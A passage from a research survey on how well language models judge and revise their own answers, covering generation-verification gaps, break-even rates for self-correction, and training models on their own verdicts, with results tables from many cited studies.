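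The same pattern appeared in much larger models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, which gives a *J* of 0.68. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, and a model's own wrong answers may be harder for it to reject because it already gives them a high probability. They did not test whether filtering a model's own answers would raise its accuracy, so this result does not contradict the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions.

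### Sudoku

A 4-by-4 sudoku is easy to check because every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4, and the starting numbers must stay in place. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 of these puzzles and asked them to reason both when solving and when checking.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | −1.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | −0.9 |
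| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Only models of about 70 billion parameters clearly gained accuracy by filtering their own answers, but two models of that size lost accuracy. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B solved almost the same share of puzzles, yet only Llama-3.1 gained. Skill at solving the puzzles did not reliably predict gains either, since Yi-1.5 34B solved more than twice as many as Llama-3.1 70B and still lost accuracy.

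When a model is almost always wrong, the filter has few right answers to find, so the gap understates the model's judging skill. A judge that accepted 90% of right grids and half of the wrong ones would have added only about 1.6 points to Qwen-2 7B's score. But the measured gap was slightly below zero, so its verdicts were probably close to uninformative.

### Repeated rounds

The gap described earlier almost vanished within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models trained on school arithmetic with yes/no verdicts. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, this took about four rounds. A larger model thus has relatively more to gain at the start but does not keep improving for longer.

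The gap shrank faster with the probability grade, and Qwen-1.5 7B lost nearly all of it after one round. The researchers link this to how much the gap varies between questions under this grade. The probability grade immediately pushes accuracy on single questions towards 0% or 100%, while yes/no verdicts raise accuracy a little on most questions.

To find out why pass@k falls at large *k* over the rounds, the researchers changed the judge. Pass@k did not fall when they filtered Qwen-1.5 7B's output using the true answers, but it still fell when they used the 72B model as the judge. Even this much stronger judge accepted enough wrong answers that, for some questions, the policy settled on them and stopped giving the right answers it had occasionally given before.

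### Written critiques in 2022 and 2023

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI models to summarise passages, say whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique of it. People more often rated larger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. People found no flaw in over 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% for the weakest models. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition, and the researchers saw no strong reason to treat it as a general law. They ranked the models by prediction error on the training task, not by parameter count, so the study gives no minimum size.

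The same study compared how well models detect flaws with how well they state them. The researchers chose between two sampled answers using either the model's estimate of how likely each was to be flawed or its written critiques. For the critiques, a person checked whether the stated flaw was real and how serious it was. On summaries, using the estimates led to better choices than using the critiques, even though the human check gave the critiques an advantage. The models could therefore detect some flaws that they failed to state, and the gap between detecting and stating flaws was about the same at every model size.

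However, the estimates may have relied on clues that had little to do with a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could have recognised the writing style of a person whose summaries were often poor. The estimates also did better than the critiques on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying a list of conditions, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. A method that uses only a model's yes/no verdicts may therefore work where one that depends on its written critiques does not, and vice versa.

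In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how large a model must be to critique answers. They collected 3,000 answers to arithmetic problems, programming exercises and questions about common misconceptions. Each model had to analyse an answer and then say whether it was correct. On arithmetic and misconceptions, every small and medium-sized base model did about as well as guessing, and only PaLM-2-L, the largest version of a Google model, was clearly better. On the programming exercises, PaLM-2-L scored only 54%.

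Larger PaLM-2 models were better than smaller ones at judging their own answers to arithmetic problems, but on questions about misconceptions, models of every size judged their answers at close to chance accuracy. Luo and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic mistakes were slips that a model could catch by checking its work, while a false belief affects a model's judgment of an answer as much as it affected the answer itself.

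The researchers deliberately made the test harder than a normal training loop. They chose wrong answers that a model had given often, and arithmetic and misconception questions on which the right answer was about as common as the most frequent wrong one. A model that scored 50% on this selection might still have had a positive *J* on its ordinary answers.

### Newer models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks. Their main measure is the same as the generation-verification gap. Models gained less from judging their own answers than from judging those of other models, and more accurate models did not gain more from judging themselves. Larger models judged more answers correctly overall, but models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

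The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families of reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the gap grows with compute. The conflict is partly due to the choice of measure, since the absolute gap did not grow with compute in their study either. Lu and colleagues suggest that these reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation is plausible, though a count of phrases does not show how many errors the models caught.

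Strong models can still find some of their own errors on harder work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three such models solved difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right, which is the score they would have received by accepting every step.

Small models can now gain a lot on some tasks by judging their own answers. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested models on computer tasks such as repairing code or setting up software by typing commands. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task, scored them, and submitted the one with the highest score. This raised its success rate from 42.0% to 54.2% on one set of tasks and from 21.6% to 35.8% on a harder set. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to 85.0% and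 56.2%. The record of each attempt includes error messages and test results, which give the model more evidence than an answer alone. Choosing the best of 32 attempts is also a stricter filter than accepting or rejecting each one, so these gains are not directly comparable with the 2 to 5 points on school arithmetic.

The model's judgement could still fail badly on particular tasks. On one task, it succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes. Suvarna and colleagues also tested GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, which achieved at least half of the possible gain when it chose among its own attempts. The near-zero gains of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore don't hold for all strong models.

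For models between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the results depend on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) had five models answer multiple-choice questions and then estimate whether each answer was correct. A model's score is how often it gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one, so chance is 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89% on science questions but only 67% on questions about misconceptions. On the misconception questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55% with one wording of the prompt and 62% with another, and TinyLlama-1.1B scored 36%. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters scored 49%, so neither more parameters nor training in reasoning guaranteed better judgement. Each model gave only one answer per question, so it could score well by recognising which questions were easy, whereas a filter usually has to tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

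Newer small models, like older ones, also tend to accept too many wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. At that ratio, a judge that rejected 5% of right answers would accept about 75% of wrong ones. Its *J* would still be positive, at about 0.2, but most wrong answers would reach training.

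The model sizes in the older studies are therefore a poor guide to current models. A model with 7 to 9 billion parameters can now be a useful judge when the task provides evidence to check. Results for models with about 1 billion parameters may still depend on the wording of the prompt. Questions about misconceptions remain difficult, as they were in 2023.

### Other explanations for the size thresholds

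Song and colleagues think the smallest models failed as judges partly because they could not follow the instructions and partly because they reasoned poorly. Their sudoku results suggest that following instructions is not enough. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2 7B gained only 0.1 points from checking its grids, about as much as the base model, while the instruction-tuned 72B version gained 23 points. Instruction tuning also made it harder to see the relative gap grow with compute, since the gap grew steadily in only one of the three instruction-tuned families they tested. Some of these models may already have learned from their own judgements during post-training, which would leave less to gain.

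The format of a verdict can make a model look like a worse judge than it is. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models with up to 32 billion parameters struggled to format their verdicts correctly when the prompts and data became more complex. *SLMJury* (2026) limited judges to ten tokens in one test, and models that always reason first used up the limit before reaching a verdict. Phalod's test read the verdict from the first token, which may partly explain the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's poor result.

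Format can also make judges look better. Song and colleagues told their judges to mark an answer as wrong if it lacked a set phrase before the final result, so a judge could raise the measured accuracy by removing badly formatted answers without checking any arithmetic. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs that did not present the answer or verdict in the required form, which isolates judging skill but leaves out failures that a developer using a small model would face.

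The training data may matter as much as the number of parameters. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pre-training data contained many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku grids. That would explain why models that could judge school arithmetic failed at checking sudoku, which is easier. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. The experiments with invented facts offer some indirect support, because the researchers controlled the training data and models became able to check a fact as their exposure to it increased.

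Training a model to judge tests more directly whether its size is the limit. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems did not make them correspondingly better at judging their own solutions, while training them only to judge improved both skills. On every benchmark in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved problems more accurately after being trained to judge than after being trained to solve. Small models therefore judge poorly at least partly because they lack practice, which pre-training on ordinary text does not reliably provide.

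## When critique and revision fix more answers than they break

A model that can judge its own answers can also try to repair them. This self-refinement raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it breaks, which becomes harder as the model's starting accuracy rises. In recent tests, unaided revision produced mixed results on ordinary reasoning questions but large gains on puzzles whose solutions are easy to check.

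### The break-even rule

The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes. The corruption rate, *k*, is the share of right answers that it breaks. If the model's accuracy before revision is *p*, revision changes it by

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,k$$

so accuracy rises only if

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\,k$$

The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of right answers that revision could break for each wrong answer it could fix. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that it rises steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. A model that is 95% accurate and breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error.

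Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. For every 1,000 answers from a model that is 75% accurate, revision fixes 75 and breaks about 38, so accuracy rises by almost 4 points. If the model is 95% accurate, revision fixes 15 and breaks about 48, so accuracy falls by more than 3 points. Revision can therefore lower a strong model's accuracy even if it fixes and breaks answers at the same rates as it does for a weak model.

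Equivalently, revision raises accuracy only if starting accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 86% in this example. If the two rates stayed constant, repeated revision would move any model's accuracy towards 86%, from above or below.

To fix an error, a model has to flag the wrong answer and then find the right one. A model that could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and answered some questions again, would on average fix as many answers as it broke, because its new answers would be as accurate as the ones they replaced. A gain beyond chance means that the model flags its wrong answers more often than its right ones, or that its second attempts are more accurate than its first.

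The rates also depend on the task and the prompt. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests and broke 28 (7.8%). It broke 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. Llama had failed 603 other tasks, so fixing 28 of those would have made up for the 28 programs it broke. Reitich did not measure how many it could fix.

### GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183

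The best-known evidence against unaided revision is an older result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024). When GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school arithmetic problems, the number it got right fell from 191 to 183.

Reitich used these totals to bound the correction and corruption rates. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so revision fixed between 0 and 9. It broke eight more than it fixed, so it broke between 8 and 17. The corruption rate was between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 may have been unable to fix its errors, or it may have fixed most of them but broken even more right answers.

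Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used an answer key to keep GPT-4 from revising its correct answers. The score rose to 195, so GPT-4 fixed exactly four of its nine errors. This does not show how many it fixed when it had to find them itself.

### Fixes and breaks in open models

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested revision in 29 open models on three sets of questions: BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage, GSM8K, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. For six of them Zhang gives full counts, from which the break-even correction rate follows:

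| Model and test | Accuracy before | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Fixes needed to break even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 6.1% | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 6.7% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% | +6.5 |
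| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 8.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors. The 8B model broke right answers more than three times as often as the 70B model, yet it gained 25.5 points while the 70B model lost 1.1. The models took different tests, so these results don't isolate the effect of model size, but they show how much starting accuracy matters.

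The largest gain may be partly due to Zhang's set-up, which evidently lowered the starting scores. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 35% on GSM8K in Zhang's tests, but 93% on a sample of the same problems in *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The cause may have been short limits on answer length or trouble extracting the final number, so some of the 8B model's "fixes" may be answers that it had left unfinished or badly formatted the first time.

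The wording of the request also changed the results. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Instructions that pushed the model to change its answer broke more answers than they fixed.

Developers can also have a model revise only selected answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to predict whether revision would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some test questions may not have been kept separate. Training the classifier also requires questions with known answers. On Corr2Cause, a similar classifier kept every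 first answer from Qwen3-Coder-30B, missing a 27.6-point gain from revision.

### Revision gains and model size

The 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues are the clearest early evidence that revision depends on scale. The models learned to revise their own summaries, with or without a written critique. Human raters preferred the larger models' revisions to the originals, but revision did little or nothing to improve the smaller models' summaries.

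Each model could keep its original summary if it judged the revision to be worse. When the researchers removed that option and used every revision, the smallest models did exceptionally badly at revising from critiques. They had evidently been rejecting many of their bad revisions.

Revising from a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, the revised summaries were only about as good as those produced by writing eight new summaries and choosing the best, which took a similar amount of computation.

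Zhang's results include a similar trend in one family of newer models. On BoolQ, revision lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 8.5 points at 7 billion parameters, 6.0 at 14 billion and 0.7 at 32 billion, and raised it by 0.2 at 72 billion. Revision worked better for the larger models even though they started with higher accuracy and so had a higher break-even point.

Other families do not follow this trend. Llama-3.1 lost about one point at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Devstral-2, with 123 billion, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50%, so many of Devstral's revised answers were probably in a format the scoring program could not read.

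### Finding the fault and fixing it

Tang and colleagues asked six models to critique and correct their own solutions to eight sets of mathematics and science questions. Five of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average. All six lost accuracy on the two sets of multiple-choice questions that demand the most scientific knowledge.

The exception was OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which gained 3.3 points. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models are better at self-critique, but the gain came from two sets on which o1-mini's first answers were unusually poor. On one of them, college mathematics, its score rose from 20% to 44% after revision, while every other model scored at least 40% at first. Its first answers on these two sets may have had a formatting problem that revision happened to correct. On the other six sets,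 it lost an average of 2.9 points.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests revision on longer, more open-ended tasks, such as essays and questions from a law exam. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. A response passes only if it meets all of them. The models could revise up to four times, either unaided or after learning which requirements they had missed.

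| Model | First answer | After unaided revision | After learning what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

High starting accuracy cannot explain the poor results of unaided revision here. Gemini 2.5 Pro began with more than two failing responses for every passing one, so it would have gained even if it had broken passing responses at twice the rate it fixed failing ones. It gained only 1.8 points because it fixed so few. The models could often make the needed changes but failed to identify what was missing. When given half of the requirements they had missed, they corrected those but still struggled with the rest.

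The feedback may also have given away part of the answer, since the researchers based most checklists on reference answers. The models still improved a great deal when they saw the whole checklist but not which items they had failed, with Llama-3.1-70B reaching 48.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.8%. Small models gained much less from the full feedback, so they seem to have trouble correcting errors as well as noticing them.

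More rounds did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 70% less reasoning after its first answer. Lee and colleagues found that in later rounds it mostly confirmed its previous solution was consistent and rarely tried another approach.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, separated finding errors from fixing them by giving five models the smallest possible hint. The models saw a mathematics question with a chosen answer, which could be wrong, and chose which of four explanations led to that answer. They then revised their choice of explanation. Without a hint, they changed wrong choices 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly tell which choices were wrong. But no model did significantly better than when it answered again without seeing its first choice.

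The researchers then told each model whether its choice was right or wrong, without revealing the right one. The models kept at least 97% of their right choices, but the share of wrong choices they fixed varied widely:

- DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37%.
- GPT-4o fixed 33%.
- Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B each fixed 17%.

A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33% of its wrong answers. Mistral and Llama did much worse than that even though the hint marked their answers as wrong, so finding the error was not their only obstacle. The hint helped them mostly by keeping them from changing right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-405B is one of the largest open models, so size alone did not make it good at fixing errors.

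Newer models did no better without a hint. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Human workers who followed the same procedure improved from 83% to 88% on average. The instructions to agree or disagree with the earlier answer may have encouraged needless changes. In a separate test where models rated film reviews, a more neutral instruction reduced the harm but did not remove it.

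### Puzzles that are easy to check

On some tasks, a model can become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own work, because the second pass gives it more computation even though it adds no new information. Tao and colleagues argue that the lack of new information makes this impossible, which is too strong as a general claim.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found large gains on SAT puzzles, which ask for true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions and, like sudoku, are easier to check than to solve. The researchers also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Their published counts give these rates for SAT and for the BBEH problems without answer choices:

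| Model | SAT: accuracy before | SAT: fixed | SAT: broken | BBEH: accuracy before | BBEH: fixed | BBEH: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 17.0% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | <1% | 38.2% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 28.8% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | <1% | 35.3% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 80.9% | 9% | <1% |

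All five models improved on both tests. On SAT, they fixed at least half of their errors and broke very few right answers. On BBEH, three models broke about a quarter of their right answers but still gained because most of their initial answers were wrong. With the same BBEH rates of fixing and breaking answers but a starting accuracy of 80%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would have lost about 15 points.

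Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected revision to help, so their results are not typical of all tasks. Within BBEH, revision tended to help more on the types of problems that two other language models rated as easier to check. Revision could also make answers worse when there was no clear right answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell.

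### Are stronger models' errors harder to fix?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each to check and correct the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which was 94.0% accurate, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5, at 66.4%, fixed 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku, at 70.4%, fixed 43 of 148 (29%).

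Li's explanation, the error-depth hypothesis, is that weaker models make more "shallow" arithmetic slips, which a second look can catch, while stronger models' remaining errors are "deeper" misunderstandings of the problem. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The hypothesis is plausible and fits Song and colleagues' earlier finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

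The evidence is weak, however. DeepSeek fixed five of only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstands a problem may misclassify the mistake too. Claude 3 Haiku fixed slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5, although a much smaller share of them (37%) were arithmetic slips, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

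Results from other studies are mixed. On the open BBEH problems, Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors, as the hypothesis predicts. But it fixed all of its few SAT errors, while Mistral Large, the least accurate model, fixed only half. In the hint experiment by Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model, fixed the largest share of its errors, and the two least accurate models fixed the smallest. How hard an error is to fix seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model's strength.

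The break-even rule explains why strong models gain less from revision even if their errors are no deeper. Li asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so the experiment did not measure corruption rates, but its counts show what corruption rate would have made each model break even. GPT-3.5 had 332 right answers and fixed 45 wrong ones, so its break-even corruption rate was 13.6%. DeepSeek had 470 right answers and fixed 5 wrong ones, so its break-even rate was only 1.1%. If DeepSeek had fixed the same share of its errors as GPT-3.5, its break-even rate would have risen only to 1.7%. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from how many answers they had right before revision.

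## Training a model on its own verdicts

A model can improve by training on its own verdicts alone, but usually less than it would with an answer key, and the weakest models hardly improve. Parameter count does not determine which models succeed. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned well from its own verdicts on an easily checked arithmetic puzzle, while one with 7 billion got worse when it trained on its own rankings of answers to more ordinary questions.

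### Votes, cutoffs and preference pairs

Qi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters on knights-and-knaves puzzles without giving them the solutions. The training puzzles had two or three characters, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and then judged each answer 16 times. With the usual cutoff of 60%, an answer counted as right if at least 10 of the 16 verdicts were "correct", and as wrong if at least 10 were "incorrect". The researchers discarded any answer with a closer vote. Repeated voting reduces the effect of random errors, but it cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

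An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same puzzle formed a preference pair for DPO. In a variant with revision, the judge also explained its verdict and the model rewrote its answer, up to four times. If the judge rejected one draft and accepted the next, those two drafts formed the pair.

For comparison, the researchers also used oracle supervision, in which the true answers replace the judge. The table shows each model's accuracy on the test puzzles. The ranges for the Gemma models cover four cutoffs from 50% to 80%, and the last column compares each model's best result from its own verdicts with the gain from oracle supervision.

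| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | With revision | Oracle | Share of oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 5.6–8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 38.4–40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 47.5–51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

No single cutoff worked for both models. The 1B model improved only at the strictest cutoff, which eliminated the 12B model's gain, possibly because it left too few pairs to learn from.

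Qi and colleagues emphasise that the 12B model with revision reached 98.5% of the oracle's accuracy. The model had most of that accuracy before training, so the 87% in the table is a fairer measure. Even that figure doesn't show that the model judged almost perfectly, because the oracle graded only first drafts, while revision gave the model new and often better answers to learn from. The researchers did not test an oracle with revision, which might have done better.

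### Weak judge or weak learner?

The 1B model's gain from true answers suggests that its judging was much of the problem. It learned from them about as well as the 4B model did, with a relative gain in accuracy of 60% compared with 50%.

The 1B model also barely improved on hard puzzles. Training with the oracle raised its accuracy from 20.9% to 32.6% on puzzles with two or three characters, but its accuracy on those with six to eight stayed at about 1%. The 4B model, trained on the same easy puzzles, improved from 10.3% to 21.4% on the hardest ones.

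Qi and colleagues then tested the judges on 50 right and 50 wrong answers to training puzzles:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.02 |
| 1B, after one round | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0.14 |
| 4B, before training | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.10 |
| 4B, after one round | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.44 |

They blame the 1B model's failure on its low recall, meaning that it rejected too many right answers. But a judge can raise its recall simply by accepting more of everything, and the 4B judge did accept more wrong answers too. What matters for DPO is how often a pair puts a right answer above a wrong one, compared with the reverse. If a verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, the ratio is

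$$\frac{a_R\,(1-a_W)}{a_W\,(1-a_R)}$$

Correctly ordered preference pairs outnumber reversed ones exactly when *J* is positive, so training on preference pairs has the same threshold as filtering. The ratio of correctly ordered to reversed pairs is 1.5 to 1 for the untrained 4B judge. For the 1B judge it is 1.1 to 1, which provides almost no training signal.

A weak policy makes this worse because many of its pairs contain two wrong answers, and such pairs can teach a model only its judge's preferences. If all the training puzzles were equally hard, roughly 60% of the 1B model's pairs would be of this kind, compared with about 14% for the 4B model.

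With 50 answers of each kind, chance alone could explain the difference between the two untrained judges. The improvement after training may also be overstated, because the test used puzzles from the training set. If the improvement is real, the 1B model ended the round as a slightly better judge than the 4B model was at the start, and a second round might have helped it. Repeated rounds were reported only for the 4B model.

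Revision also worked better for the larger models. In a sample of 100 answers, one revision by the 4B model fixed 27 of 41 wrong answers and broke 12 of 59 right ones. It fixed 66% of its wrong answers, far more than the 29% it needed to break even. The 1B model broke almost as many answers as it fixed, even though it started with many more wrong answers than right ones. It must therefore have fixed a far smaller share of its wrong answers than it broke of its right ones.

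### What further rounds add

Two more rounds of training on its own verdicts raised the 4B model's score from 40.7% to 44.1%. Training on puzzles with two or three characters and then on puzzles with four or five brought it to 44.8%, while the same sequence with true answers in place of the model's verdicts brought it to 53.3%.

The order in which the model used its own verdicts and true answers mattered. With its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and true answers on the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers in both stages. With true answers first and its own verdicts second, it reached at most 48.0%, little better than the 46.6% from the first stage alone. Developers with only a few known answers may therefore do best to save them for the harder problems.

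The extra rounds barely widened the range of puzzles the model could solve. Over three rounds, its accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13 points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training mostly made the model more likely to succeed on any one attempt at puzzles it could already solve.

### Is 30% a threshold?

Starting accuracy predicts these results better than model size does, which gives some support to the minimum of about 30% that Qi and colleagues suggest. Qwen2.5-7B has more parameters than Gemma 4B but started with lower accuracy and achieved a much smaller share of the oracle's gain. However, it gained two points from a start of 17%, so 30% is not a strict minimum. With only four models from two families, the results fit a gradual improvement as well as they fit a threshold.

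The 30% threshold also depends on which puzzles are counted. It is an average over puzzles with up to eight characters, but the models trained on puzzles with two or three. On those, Gemma 1B started at 21%, Qwen at 41% and Gemma 4B at 62%, so the threshold measured on the training puzzles would be closer to 60%.

A different prompt might change it again. In tests of four prompts on 60 questions, the 4B judge's accuracy on the puzzles ranged from 53% to 60%, and a 27B judge's ranged from 68% to 90%. Both judges were least accurate with the prompt written specifically for these puzzles, which seems to be the one the researchers used in the main experiments.

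### Smaller gains on ordinary mathematics

High starting accuracy does not guarantee a large gain either. Qi and colleagues trained two models on their own verdicts about 20,000 problems from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions, and tested them on standard mathematics sets:

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 90.6% |
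| MATH-500 | 75.8% → 77.4% | 73.5% → 76.0% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7% → 55.1% | 49.7% → 51.5% |
| Word problems with tables | 84.5% → 87.4% | 91.9% → 92.3% |

Gemma gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, compared with almost 10 on the puzzles. It had room to improve further, since it solved 94% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs helped little and lowered some scores.

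The researchers suspect that the judge could not tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended problems. They could not test this with an oracle, because many of the training problems have no answer that a program can check. In a separate test on MATH problems, Gemma 4B's verdicts were correct 81% to 89% of the time. This is not much better than accepting every answer, which would be correct about three-quarters of the time because the model gets about that share of such problems right. The test also used different problems from the training set, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the verdicts used in training were.

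### Self-rewarding models at 70 and 7 billion parameters

Many requests, such as those for advice, have no single right answer. Self-rewarding models handle these by grading their own replies and training on the best and worst. In the original version, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote four replies to each request, scored each out of five, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring pair with DPO.

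Yuan and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons before it trained on its own scores, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Before the first round, they had already trained it on 3,200 replies written by people and on 1,630 examples of judging, which they had checked against human rankings. The method brought no improvement in mathematics or logic.

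Smaller models had more trouble. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with about 7 billion parameters, and their accuracy fell in the first round when they scored their replies in words. *CREAM* therefore ranked replies by how much more probable each had become than it was under the original model. This measure is closer to a confidence reward than to a verdict, and it did not solve the problem. The table gives average accuracy after two rounds on five sets of science, social and arithmetic questions.

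| Training signal | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 49.4% | 80.2% |
| Own rankings | 40.1% | 80.7% |
| Own rankings with CREAM | 50.5% | 83.4% |
| Outside judge | 59.4% | 82.1% |

The two models are about the same size, but Llama-2 lost nine points while Llama-3 barely changed. Llama-3 also got worse with more rounds, falling to 68.6% after five.

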